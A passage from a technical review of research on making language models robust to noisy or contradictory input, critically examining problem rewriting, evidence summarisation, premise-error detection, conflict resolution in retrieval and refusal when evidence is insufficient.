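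The top of the range comes from Qwen2.5-72B at Level 4, where accuracy rose from 70.68% to 81.82% with rewriting. Without rewriting, the model's accuracy dipped at Level 4, from 79.77% at Level 3, then recovered to 81.36% at the noisier Level 5. Llama-3.1-70B had a similar dip at Level 4 and also made its largest gain there. Both dips recurred when the prompt included a worked example, so they are probably not just chance, but the amount of noise can't explain them either. Until the cause is known, the gains at Level 4 are a poor guide to what rewriting does.

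Two of the losses are awkward for the method. Rewriting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.3 points at Level 5 and Claude 3.5's by 4.3 points on clean problems. These differences correspond to 10 and 19 problems out of 440. For an accuracy near 80%, the 95% margin of sampling error is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 440) ≈ 0.037

That is about 3.7 points either way for each score. Both prompts used the same problems, so a sharper test would count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right. Without those counts, GPT-4o's loss could easily be chance, and Claude's is borderline. Adding one worked example turned both losses into gains, of 2.5 points for GPT-4o at Level 5 and 0.7 points for Claude on clean problems. Still, without an example, rewriting didn't improve GPT-4o's score at any level, so that version of the prompt may lower its score slightly.

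Rewriting barely changed the two reasoning models' scores. At Level 5, it gave QwQ-32B two more correct answers and o3-mini four more. They had almost no lost accuracy to recover, since o3-mini had dropped only 2.5 points between the clean problems and Level 5, and QwQ-32B had not dropped at all. Zhang and colleagues found in QwQ-32B's responses that it already corrected the text one statement at a time as it reasoned, which makes a separate cleaning step largely redundant.

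o3-mini's small gains may nevertheless be real, because it improved at every level, with and without a worked example. The levels share the same templates, so these aren't twelve independent tests. QwQ-32B's high scores need a different caution. The researchers used it to check their templates, and they reviewed and revised any on which it scored below 80%. The final problems may therefore suit that model unusually well.

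### Removing noise or just restating the problem?

Rewriting recovered little of the accuracy that Llama-3.1-70B lost when irrelevant sentences were the only noise, though it should help a lot in this case if it works by removing distractors. Adding all of the irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy from 77.27% to 68.64%, and rewriting the noisy problems raised it only to 70.26%. Rewriting did somewhat better with Llama-3.2-3B, raising accuracy from 15.54% to 19.46%.

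The rewritten problems don't always leave out the distractors. In one problem, a rink has 92 bumper cars and a shipment of 11 grey ones will arrive next week. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B counted the grey cars among the 92 and concluded that the rink had 2 green cars. After training, the model still mentioned the shipment in its rewritten problem, but ignored the 11 cars when solving it and correctly answered 14. Restating a problem may help a model work out how the facts relate, even when the restatement removes nothing.

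The wording of the prompt may also help. The rewriting prompt includes a warning that the problem is noisy and contains irrelevant information, which an ordinary step-by-step prompt lacks. Such a warning helped on GSM-IC even without rewriting. To separate the two effects, an experiment with this prompt would need a third condition, in which the model gets the same warning but doesn't rewrite the problem.

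A smaller experiment on factual questions gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues wrote 150 questions about short passages and added noise in the same way. Rewriting raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 22 points on clean passages and 10 at Level 5, but it lowered Claude 3.5's by 3 to 10 points at every level. Without rewriting, GPT-4o scored 50% at all six levels. The researchers suspect that the commercial models often answered from the question without relying on the passage, in which case cleaning the passage could make little difference.

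They also credit the method with reducing hallucinations under heavy noise. However, they measured only the accuracy of final answers.

### Very low scores for the small Llama models

Llama-3.1-8B solved 18.92% of the clean problems, fewer than the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Llama-3.1-70B solved 77.27%. The problems are school arithmetic, so the 8B model probably had the mathematical ability to solve more than a fifth of them.

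Answer formatting is a plausible cause. The prompt required the final answer in a box, written with a typesetting command, so that a program could extract it. A model that found the right number but left out the box would presumably have scored zero. Llama3 had similar trouble with the answer format in the experiments with random documents.

Other results support this. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher at Level 4 (21.59%) than on clean problems, so something other than noise must have caused most of its failures. After light training, Llama-3.2-3B more than doubled its accuracy on clean problems, from 22.95% to 49.54%, and solved about 70% of ordinary GSM8K problems. The training used a very low learning rate, so each update changed the model's parameters only slightly. That seems more likely to teach an answer format than arithmetic. Rescoring the original responses by the last number in each would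 show whether the models had solved the problems.

If formatting is the main cause, the gains for the small Llama models are hard to interpret. Rewriting raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 7.4 points on clean problems and 3.2 points at Level 5. If rewriting worked only by removing noise, it should have helped more at Level 5 than on clean problems.

### Training models to rewrite

Zhang and colleagues also trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on Level 5 problems. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to imitate refined problems and solutions written by QwQ-32B. The training data included only solutions with the right answer. Then, in reinforcement learning, each model wrote eight responses to a problem, and a program rewarded those with the right answer, regardless of the quality of the rewritten problem.

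In their abstract, the researchers put the gains at 4–13% for fine-tuning and 3–25% for reinforcement learning. The gains over the untrained models in their results table are larger, at 4 to 22 points after fine-tuning and 3 to 36 after both stages. Much of this improvement did not come from rewriting. To isolate the effect of rewriting, the researchers retrained two of the models without that step, using a prompt that still described the problem as noisy.

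| Accuracy at Level 5 | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.50% | 33.64% |
| Fine-tuned without rewriting | 30.00% | 35.23% |
| Fine-tuned with rewriting | 34.77% | 41.14% |
| Both stages without rewriting | 41.36% | 40.23% |
| Both stages with rewriting | 48.41% | 45.00% |

Rewriting raised accuracy by 4.8 to 7.1 points. For Llama-3.2-3B, the two stages of training together raised accuracy by almost 36 points, about 29 of which came without rewriting. This comparison is better evidence than the prompt experiment because both versions of each model had been trained on noisy problems and given a warning about noise.

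Extra computation could still explain part of the improvement from rewriting. The models that rewrote the problem used 8 to 31% more tokens, and a model given the same number of extra tokens for ordinary reasoning might also have improved. The training and test problems may also have been too similar. The researchers generated ten problems from each template and split them 7:1:2 into training, validation and test sets. If they split each template's problems this way, the trained models had already practised on the test problems with different names and numbers. That would inflate the gains from training more than it would inflate the difference between training with and without rewriting.

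Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of entropy, or how unpredictable the text is. They used a related measure, perplexity, which is lower when a model can predict the text more easily. For Qwen2.5-3B, perplexity fell from 62.00 for the noisy problems to 10.69 for the versions written after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, both perplexity (36.64) and accuracy were higher than after fine-tuning, so more predictable text is evidently not always more useful. Deleting a surprising fact would also lower perplexity, even if the problem couldn't be solved without it.

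### Highlighting evidence in long documents

A school arithmetic problem is short enough to rewrite in full. But in a long document, the few useful sentences may be thousands of words apart, and a model has to find them before it can combine them. In *Highlight-Then-Summarize*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models to find and combine such sentences in three stages.

The researchers first divide the document into labelled blocks. The model lists the evidence it needs, with the label of the block that supports each item. It then combines this evidence into a question-conditioned summary, and finally answers. If D is the document, q the question, E the evidence, S the summary and a the answer, the probability of the whole response is:

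p(E, S, a | D, q) = p(E | D, q) × p(S | D, q, E) × p(a | D, q, E, S)

Each stage can use everything before it, including the original document, so this is also appending.

In one example, the task is to find the percentage change in a company's annual operating cash flow from 2009 to 2010, using an input of about 65,000 tokens. The model extracts $10,159 million for 2009 and $18,595 million for 2010, then calculates an increase of about 83% in its summary. The final stage only has to repeat the result. Because the summary is also a chain of thought, it is hard to tell how much of any gain comes from condensing the document.

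Xia and colleagues started from two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned them on 4,228 examples with model evidence, summaries and answers, then used reinforcement learning on another 2,419. The reward was:

R = R_structure × [λ R_answer + (1 − λ) × 2 R_evidence R_summary / (R_evidence + R_summary)]

R_structure reduces the reward if part of the response is missing or malformed. R_answer scores the answer, and λ sets how much that score counts compared with the intermediate stages. R_evidence depends on whether the cited passages exist and overlap with the reference evidence. R_summary measures how closely the summary's wording matches a reference summary.

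The final score is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it stays low if either one is low. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5. A model that finds the right passages but summarises them badly therefore gets a low final score.

A summary can match a reference summary almost word for word and still get a figure wrong. In one failure, the trained 14B model found a relevant passage about the novel *The Vegetarian*. It then wrote that the judges of the International Booker Prize had called the book unsettling, subtle and beautiful, which was not in the passage. This claim went into the summary and led the model to a wrong answer on a question that the original Qwen2.5 model had answered correctly. Xia and colleagues don't measure how often summaries are unfaithful in this way.

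### Longer summaries and stronger writers

Before training anything, the researchers tested whether an extra summary would help Qwen3.5-Flash answer questions about documents averaging 15,190 tokens. Qwen3.5-Flash wrote one set of summaries in a separate pass, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote another for comparison. Neither model had access to the reference answers.

| What Qwen3.5-Flash saw | Length of summary | Accuracy |
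|---|---|---|
| Document only | None | 72.6% |
| Document and its own summary | 0.14K tokens | 69.3% |
| Document and its own summary | 0.60K tokens | 77.8% |
| Document and its own summary | 1.04K tokens | 85.9% |
| Document and Claude's summary | 0.46K tokens | 96.7% |
| Claude's summary only | 0.46K tokens | 93.0% |

Each accuracy is the average across three groups of documents, divided by length. The percentages in each group fit totals of 88, 89 and 23 questions. If those totals are right, the model answered 150 of the 200 questions correctly from the document alone, 147 with the shortest summary and 174 with the longest. The 3.3-point loss from the shortest summary would then be a difference of only three questions, which could well be chance. The gain of 24 questions from the longest summary is much less likely to be chance.

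Which model wrote the summary mattered more than the summary's length. Accuracy was 19 points higher with Claude's summaries than with Qwen's medium ones, even though Claude's were shorter. A good summary written with the question in view may contain or nearly contain the answer, so much of this gain probably reflects Claude's better reading of the documents. The result doesn't show what a model can achieve by summarising for itself.

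A second answering model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 89.0% with the document alone and 97.4% with only the summary by Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is the smaller model, so the gain is unlikely to come from having a stronger model write the summary. This is good evidence that a summary can make a long document easier to use, although using two models still took more computation than using one.

The same problem affects the summaries that Qwen wrote for itself. For the longest ones, it read the document an extra time and wrote about 1,000 more tokens. Accuracy rose with summary length, but this may have been because longer summaries left out fewer facts or because they contained more reasoning. Xia and colleagues didn't compare the summaries with an ordinary chain of thought using the same number of tokens, or with a vote over several answers. Either comparison would help separate the effect of summarising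 from that of extra computation.

Replacing the document with a summary and appending the summary to the document gave similar results here. With Claude's summaries, Qwen answered about four more questions correctly when the summary was appended than when it replaced the document, and Opus answered two fewer. Appending was clearly worse in Weston and Sukhbaatar's experiment, where the original text often suggested a wrong answer. Most of a long document is simply irrelevant to the question.

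### What happens when the summary is removed

The trained models did well on a set of seven long-document tasks, as long as responses had to be short. With a limit of 4,000 output tokens, the 14B model averaged 32.60, compared with 19.14 for the model it started from and 22.43 for the larger Qwen3.8-27B. The tasks use different scoring methods, so these averages are not accuracies.

The 4,000-token limit explains much of the trained 14B model's lead over Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model that completed only 41% of its responses within that limit. Highlighting and summarising kept the 14B model's responses short, but with 16,000 tokens Qwen3.8-27B scored 43.72, while the 14B model reached only 33.56.

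Some of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5 models must also come from practice on similar questions, because two of the seven test benchmarks, Frames and MRCR, were among the largest sources of training data. On LongBenchV2, which Xia and colleagues treat as unlike the training data, the 14B model's score fell slightly after training, from 35.82 to 35.42. On AA-LCR, another unfamiliar task, it rose from 13.56 to 26.86.

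To measure how much the summary contributed, the researchers let the trained models write one but prevented them from using it when they answered. The average score fell by 8.47 points for the 14B model and 9.90 for the 7B model. These drops show how much the models had learned to rely on the summary, which sometimes already contained the result. A model trained from the start to answer without a summary might have lost much less. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models with and without rewriting, which comes closer to testing whether rewriting helps.

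### Selecting sentences or summarising them

Summarising involves choosing what to keep and rewording it. A simpler method would select the relevant sentences and leave them unchanged. This would avoid some errors, because copying sentences can't add false claims that weren't in the input.

In the experiment with hidden components, the 14B model averaged 24.13 with its evidence but not its summary, 28.35 with its summary but not its evidence, and 22.28 with neither. By this rough comparison, the summary was more useful than the list of evidence, at least to a model that had learned to use both.

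The results for R3 prompting are less one-sided. The average score across its five test sets was 80.7% for an ordinary chain of thought, 83.2% with only the selection step, 82.0% with only the restatement as variables, and 85.8% with both. Selecting sentences helped slightly more than restating them, perhaps because the facts in a short arithmetic problem are already close together, so restating them helps less than summarising a long document would.

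*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, a University of Trieste master's thesis (Candussio, 2026), compares original, summarised and filtered text more directly. Its questions require a model to combine facts from several passages. The model proposes an answer, comments on whether it is correct, and then makes a final choice. Candussio reports that this procedure gives better answers than a direct response or a chain of thought alone, but that comparison does not show whether summarising or filtering the text helps.

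The set-up also limits what the comparison can show about noise. Each question in HotpotQA normally comes with two relevant passages and eight distracting ones, but Candussio kept only the relevant two. Summarising or filtering them tests whether shorter text helps when the input is already fairly clean. The filter keeps the sentences that most influence the model's output, which may not be the most relevant ones. A distractor can also strongly influence the output, so with noisier input the filter might keep some sentences it should remove.

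## Does resolving contradictions before answering reduce hallucination?

Checking the input for errors before answering makes models much less likely to repeat those errors. In one test, the share of faulty questions on which Llama-3.1-8B accepted or ignored the error fell from 57% to 11%. The evidence for making the input consistent instead is mixed. Answering from one consistent group of documents helped when a question had a single right answer but hurt when it had several. A brief search found no experiment in which a model first rewrites contradictory statements as one consistent summary and then answers from it.

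### Three consistent accounts of one meeting

Suppose a model receives four claims:

1. The meeting was on Tuesday.
2. The meeting was on Wednesday.
3. Ann attended in person.
4. Ann was abroad on Tuesday.

There was only one meeting, and it took place in Ann's home country. Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true. Claims 1, 3 and 4 can't all be true either, although any two of them can.

The model has to drop at least one claim to make this input consistent. A largest consistent selection is a set of claims from the input that can all be true together, where adding any other claim from the input would create a contradiction. Such selections can differ in size, and this input has three.

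| Claims kept | Day of the meeting | Did Ann attend? |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | Wednesday | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | Tuesday | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | Tuesday | No |

All three selections are consistent, so consistency alone gives no basis for choosing among them. None of the four claims appears in every selection. All three selections imply that the meeting was on Tuesday or Wednesday, but a summary that said only this would answer neither question in the table.

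Checking claims in pairs isn't enough, as with the bill for the pens in the first section. If the model drops the Wednesday claim, the other three pass every pairwise check.

The model therefore needs another rule for choosing. It could choose by source, preferring the organiser's calendar to a colleague's memory. It could choose by date, preferring the latest message, which works if someone moved the meeting but not if that message contains a slip. Or it could choose by majority, keeping whatever most documents repeat, which fails if they all copied the same mistake. Counting claims favours Wednesday, by three to two. But if two more documents repeated the claim about Tuesday, both selections that include it would have four claims, so the count would favour Tuesday but be tied on whether Ann attended.

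A clean summary doesn't show which rule the model used to resolve contradictions. For example, "The meeting was on Tuesday and Ann attended" is consistent and the input supports each half, so it would pass a faithfulness check. It could still be wrong about the day, whether Ann attended, or both.

The alternative, as with the two pen prices, is to state the conflict: "The sources give two different days for the meeting. If it was on Tuesday, Ann can't have both attended it and been abroad."

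### How DEDUCE handles a faulty question

Wang and colleagues keep the errors visible in their method, DEDUCE, which uses the truth and consistency checks described in the first section. One of their test questions states that William Lipscomb won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1976, then asks why he won the Chemistry prize in 1977. In fact, he won the Chemistry prize in 1976. Without DEDUCE, the model described his research on boranes and mentioned neither error.

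DEDUCE has three stages:

1. **Detect.** The model splits the question into minimal claims, including implied ones, and runs both checks. It then writes a diagnostic summary of one or two sentences explaining what is wrong.
2. **Devise.** The model drafts a strategy for answering. In a second role, it reviews the draft for missed errors, unnecessary corrections and steps that wouldn't lead to a useful answer. If the two roles disagree, the model acts as an arbiter and writes the final strategy.
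3. **Correct.** The model follows the strategy. It points out the errors, gives the correct facts and answers the question.

With DEDUCE, the model replied that Lipscomb had won the Chemistry prize in 1976, not the Physics prize, and then explained why.

The diagnostic summary lists faults in the input rather than rewriting it into a consistent version, and the original question stays in the prompt beside the summary. The model is also instructed not to give the correct answer in the summary, although it did so in the Lipscomb example.

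All the checks rely on what the model learned in training. DEDUCE could therefore report that the four claims about the meeting conflict, but it would have no basis for choosing a day. The contradictions in MisFactQA, Wang and colleagues' test set, are easier to resolve because they concern public facts. One question states that David Trimble won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1998 and then asks why he won it in 1999. A model that learned the right year in training can resolve the contradiction.

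MisFactQA contains 1,140 faulty questions. The researchers wrote them by replacing one detail of a true fact with a plausible wrong one, such as another year. Each question contains a false premise, a contradiction or several errors. Two people checked every question, and the researchers kept only those both agreed on.

### Contradictions are easier to catch than false premises

Wang and colleagues compared types of error by writing sound and faulty questions from the same background information. Without DEDUCE, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 75% of the sound questions, 45% of those with a contradiction, 25% of those with several errors and 15% of those with a false premise. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62%, 32%, 19% and 16%, in the same order.

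A model can find a contradiction by comparing statements in the text, but it can't catch a plausible false premise this way because nothing else in the question contradicts it.

The researchers repeated the comparison with different prompts. Each cell in the table gives three accuracies: with a plain prompt, with a warning that the question may contain errors, and with a request to reason step by step.

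| Model | Sound question | Contradiction | False premise | Several errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 / 64 / 80% | 34 / 49 / 30% | 12 / 43 / 37% | 19 / 50 / 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77 / 77 / 77% | 40 / 48 / 71% | 12 / 12 / 8% | 23 / 34 / 32% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80 / 82 / 81% | 55 / 64 / 66% | 6 / 23 / 21% | 44 / 66 / 46% |
| Gemma3-12B | 59 / 59 / 69% | 11 / 13 / 29% | 0 / 1 / 1% | 9 / 8 / 18% |

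Step-by-step reasoning made Qwen2.5-7B much better at handling contradictions but slightly worse at handling false premises. Writing out the claims may expose a contradiction, whereas a false premise can become the first step of the reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B shows the opposite pattern, so this explanation doesn't cover every model.

On sound questions, the warning raised accuracy slightly for three models and lowered it by less than half a point for Gemma. This is some evidence that simple warnings do little harm, but it doesn't show how DEDUCE handles sound questions.

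### Finding an error is not enough

Wang and colleagues measured hallucination more directly than most researchers. Their "misleading rate" is the share of faulty questions on which the model either accepts the false claim or ignores it and answers wrongly. The table compares the unaided models with the same models given worked examples or the DEDUCE prompts.

| Model | Misleading rate: unaided | Worked examples | DEDUCE | Accuracy: unaided | Worked examples | DEDUCE |
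|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.5% | 37.5% | 18.2% | 39.0% | 49.4% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 18.2% | 10.9% | 30.2% | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 71.9% | 52.3% | 20.1% | 24.2% | 36.2% | 57.8% |

DEDUCE did best on every model, but its advantage over worked examples varied. With Llama-3.1-8B, the examples alone raised accuracy by 34 points, compared with 40 for DEDUCE. The researchers also tested a trained version, DEDUCE-Tuning, which does the checking without separate prompts. With DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, it reached 84.6%, compared with 83.8% for worked examples and 69.9% for the unaided model.

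The researchers removed parts of DEDUCE one at a time to find out which ones mattered. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on MisFactQA. The correction rate is the share of faulty questions on which the model identified most of the errors.

| Version | Accuracy | Misleading rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | 30.16% | 57.49% | 36.23% |
| DEDUCE | 70.01% | 10.87% | 79.35% |
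| Without the diagnostic summary | 65.57% | 12.02% | 77.60% |
| Without the strategy | 44.75% | 17.21% | 70.28% |

Removing the summary of the input's errors lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, while removing the strategy for dealing with them lowered it by 25.3. The summary therefore added little once the model had a strategy.

Without the strategy, the misleading rate stayed low, at 17%, so the model still rejected most of the false claims. But it corrected 70% of the questions and gave accurate replies to only 45%, so at least a quarter of its replies corrected the question but weren't scored as accurate. Some of these probably stopped after the correction, and others may have replaced one false statement with another. Only the second kind is a hallucination, and the scores don't separate the two.

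The strategy mattered less on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Removing the strategy lowered the score by 3.3 points, and removing the summary lowered it by 4.3. A plan for finding the right answer probably helps less when the options already include it.

Other experiments suggest that detecting contradictions without resolving them helps little. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) tested GPT-4o on logic problems with contradictory premises. Given "A implies B", "A" and "not B", the model often pointed out the inconsistency and then concluded B anyway. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind DEDUCE) found a similar pattern with retrieved documents. The full system answered 71.4% of questions correctly on one test set. When it detected conflicts but had no procedure for resolving them, it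 scored 58.2%, only slightly above the 54.8% it scored without detection.

In DEDUCE, accuracy generally peaked within two rounds of drafting and review, and Wang and colleagues warn that too much discussion may add noise or make hallucinations worse. DEDUCE corrects the errors before it starts answering, which is when Feng and colleagues found corrections helped most.

### What happens to sound questions?

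A method that looks for errors may also find them where there are none. Wang and colleagues don't report how often DEDUCE does this. The misleading rate and the correction rate cover only faulty questions. Another of their test sets, FalseQA, includes 213 questions with true premises, but they don't report results for these separately.

Even a low rate of false alarms could cancel the benefit. If one question in ten contained an error, DEDUCE would prevent about 4.7 misled replies per 100 questions, based on the Llama-3.1-8B figures. But if it wrongly "corrected" more than about 5% of the 90 sound questions, it would spoil more replies than it saved.

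In one of the paper's examples of success, DEDUCE appears to have marked a true claim as false. The question was what kind of clothing is illegal in the US, and the correct option was that most clothing is legal except for certain masks. The claim it marked as false was that some types of clothing are illegal, which the exception for masks makes true. The model still chose the correct option, but without options to choose from, it might have answered that no clothing is illegal.

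Testing a model only on faulty input can be misleading. In the logic problems used by Bao and colleagues, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a set of facts and rules. If the facts contradict each other, the expected answer to every question is "False". A model that always answered "False" would get full marks on the contradictory problems without noticing any contradiction, so the table needs both columns.

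| Method | Sound problems | Contradictory problems |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 50.0% | 86.5% |
| Training on more varied problems | 52.5% | 97.2% |
| Training to check the facts first | 98.8% | 70.5% |
| Conflict-Aware Fusion | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 78.9% | 56.0% |

After training on more varied problems, the model did very well in the last column but got almost half of the sound problems wrong, so it may have learned to answer "False" too readily.

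Conflict-Aware Fusion avoids this by training the model in four stages. The model first learns to verify the facts before deducing anything. It then learns to prefer solutions that stop at a contradiction over those that continue. In the third stage, it learns to make the same predictions when a rule appears in logically equivalent wording. In the last stage, a program that derives the correct answers rewards the model for matching them.

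The third stage made the smaller of the two models, Qwen2-1.5B, much better at handling reworded rules, but cut its accuracy on contradictory problems from 100% to 34.4%. The model had learned to ignore differences in wording, but had also begun to ignore differences that changed the answer. The last stage restored its accuracy on these problems. Training other models to ignore noise could have the same effect.

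The perfect scores come from problems built on the same template as the training data, so they are weak evidence of performance on ordinary text. A smaller model, trained in the same way, recognised 89.4% of contradictions between everyday sentences, compared with 34.1% after ordinary training. That test also included only contradictory pairs, so it doesn't measure how often the model reports a contradiction where there is none.

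"False" is a questionable answer in any case. A model following this rule would answer "False" when asked whether the meeting was on Tuesday, and again when asked about Wednesday. All the consistent selections agree on only one thing about the day, that it was Tuesday or Wednesday, and the two answers together contradict it. By the definition used here, that is a hallucination, even though the benchmark would count both answers as correct. "The premises conflict" would be a better answer.

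The rule also means that GPT-4o's score of 56.0% doesn't show how often the model noticed the contradiction. Bao and colleagues take the score to mean that the model reasoned past the contradiction in the other 44% of cases. But in a small sample of the contradictory problems, the answer to 30 of 42 questions would have been "False" even if the model had ignored the contradiction.

### The nearest tests of a consistent summary

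*HalluClean* (2025) includes a prompt that comes close to resolving contradictions before answering. The model checks whether two texts contradict each other and, if they do, always revises the second to agree with the first. If the first text puts a meeting on Tuesday and the second puts it on Wednesday, both put it on Tuesday after the revision, and one unverified claim now looks like two sources in agreement. The procedure ends there, and the model isn't asked to answer a question from the revised text.

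Two methods that other researchers used for comparison come closer. Both select consistent documents and answer from those, without rewriting them.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested one of these, NLI-Filter, against ConflictRAG. In NLI-Filter, a small model looks for contradictions between pairs of retrieved documents, and GPT-4o-mini then answers from a consistent subset of them. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct on three test sets.

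| What GPT-4o-mini received | ConflictQA | NQ-Conflict | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the documents | 49.2% | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| Only the top-ranked document | 52.3% | 55.8% | 49.1% |
| A consistent subset (NLI-Filter) | 57.8% | 61.5% | 55.1% |
| All the documents, with instructions to find and resolve conflicts | 63.1% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| ConflictRAG's resolved documents and notes on the conflicts | 68.9% | 71.4% | 65.8% |

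Answering from a consistent subset of the documents raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points. Keeping all the documents and prompting the model to find, classify and resolve the conflicts in a single response worked better. Filtering can only discard documents, while a model given all of them can also use a conflict as information, for example when one of two guidelines is ten years older than the other.

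ConflictRAG handles each type of conflict differently. If documents give different facts, it scores each source for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and agreement with the others. If they describe different periods, it prioritises the latest. If they express different opinions, it presents all of them and attributes each one.

This scoring picked the right source 82.7% of the time on 200 human-checked factual conflicts, compared with 78.3% when a model chose the source itself. Authority and recency mattered most. Leaving out agreement between sources lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points.

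ConflictRAG also adds notes that tell the reader about the conflict. Removing them lowered accuracy on NQ-Conflict from 71.4% to 70.1% and the average transparency rating from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. Evidently, showing readers a conflict doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

The judge may have favoured answers that contained the notes, because scores fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points when Wang, Li and colleagues removed the notes from finished answers. Their cautious estimate of ConflictRAG's lead over the single-prompt method is therefore 3.1 to 3.7 points instead of 5.3 to 6.1. The researchers measured correctness, so their results don't show how many unsupported statements remained in the correct answers.

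### One right answer or several?

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tests the other selection method, Astute RAG. The model first writes a passage about the question from its training. It then groups this passage and the retrieved documents by agreement, and answers from the group it rates most reliable. This is close to choosing one consistent selection.

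The researchers compared it with supplying all the documents together and with their own method, MADAM-RAG. They counted a response as correct only if it included every right answer and no wrong answer from a false document. The score is therefore stricter than ordinary accuracy and partly measures factual error.

| Model and method | FaithEval: one right answer | AmbigDocs: several right answers | RAMDocs: mixed |
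|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, all documents | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Astute RAG | 37.1% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, all documents | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Astute RAG | 44.6% | 39.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MADAM-RAG | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, all documents | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Astute RAG | 34.0% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
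| GPT-4o-mini, MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

In FaithEval, some documents contain misinformation and only one answer is right. Choosing a consistent group raised scores on FaithEval by 6 to 13 points. In AmbigDocs, the documents describe different people or things with the same name, and several answers are right. The same procedure lowered every model's score on AmbigDocs, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 51.5% to 15.0%.

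A model that can't tell a false document from one about a different Michael Jordan will likewise sometimes delete a correct answer to make a summary consistent. Astute RAG also adds the model's own knowledge, so consistency isn't the only difference between the methods. Still, this is the best available evidence that making the input consistent can help or harm, depending on why the sources disagree.

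### Keeping the documents apart

MADAM-RAG gives each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers the question from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, combines their answers. The agents then receive the combined answer and its explanation, and can defend or revise their own answers. This repeats for up to three rounds, stopping early if no agent changes its answer.

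In one example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor with the same name, and a third falsely gives 1998 for the player. The aggregator keeps the first two dates because they belong to different people, and rejects the third.

Each agent in effect writes a question-conditioned summary, and the aggregator reads these summaries instead of the documents. Unlike a single consistent summary, they keep the disagreement visible until the aggregator has compared them.

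MADAM-RAG had the highest score in every comparison in the table, but it can use far more computation than the ordinary method. RAMDocs has an average of 5.5 documents per question, so three full rounds would take about 20 model calls instead of one. The researchers don't compare MADAM-RAG with an ordinary prompt that uses the same amount of computation. On FaithEval, debating for more than one round added 5.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B.

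Debate also doesn't remove the problem of false majorities. The researchers took 200 questions with two right answers, each supported by one document, and added between one and three false documents. The scores for the ordinary method and Astute RAG both fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell, but remained the highest. Even on the standard RAMDocs questions, only about 69% of MADAM-RAG's answers were correct, and the rest came from misinformation or some other error.

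### When a document contradicts the model's memory

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses conflicts between a retrieved document and what the model learned in training. Its method, TCR, leaves the text unchanged and calculates three numbers: how closely the document matches the question in topic, how well the two agree on facts, and how likely the model is to know the answer without help. The model receives these numbers as extra input and learns how far to trust the document.

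The model replaced its own answer with the document's much less often when it was confident in its own knowledge. It switched about 42% of the time when its estimated ability to answer unaided was below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 4% of the time when the estimate was above 0.7. This behaviour is sensible only if the estimate is accurate, since a model can be confident about an outdated fact.

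According to the abstract, TCR reduced the rate at which misleading documents override correct knowledge by 29.3 points. The results table doesn't support this. It marks lower rates as better, but the rate for Llama-3-8B on one test set is 61.9 with TCR and 19.5 without it. The label may be reversed, but the improvement would then be 42.4 points, which doesn't match the abstract either. In a separate test that is easier to interpret, with a single web page as the source, Llama-3-8B answered 54.8% of questions correctly with TCR and 51.2% with Astute RAG.

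### Declining to answer

Sometimes the documents can't support any answer, and the best way to avoid a hallucination is to refuse. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four models to work through in writing whether to answer or refuse. The model first records whether each document supports an answer and extracts its key fact. It then classifies the documents as agreeing, complementary, divided in opinion, partly outdated or partly false. Finally, it answers with citations or refuses.

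The test set has 608 answerable questions and 128 for which the documents are insufficient. Refusal F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's refusals that were right and the share of required refusals that it made. Grounding is the share of claims that cite a document that supports them. Recall is the share of responses that adopt the right answer. The table gives scores before and after training, with the most detailed prompt.

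| Model | Refusal F1 | Grounding | Recall of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 → 0.911 | 0.617 → 0.838 | 0.561 → 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.367 → 0.905 | 0.851 → 0.812 | 0.733 → 0.749 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.255 → 0.926 | 0.705 → 0.852 | 0.634 → 0.727 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.352 → 0.826 | 0.624 → 0.796 | 0.563 → 0.644 |

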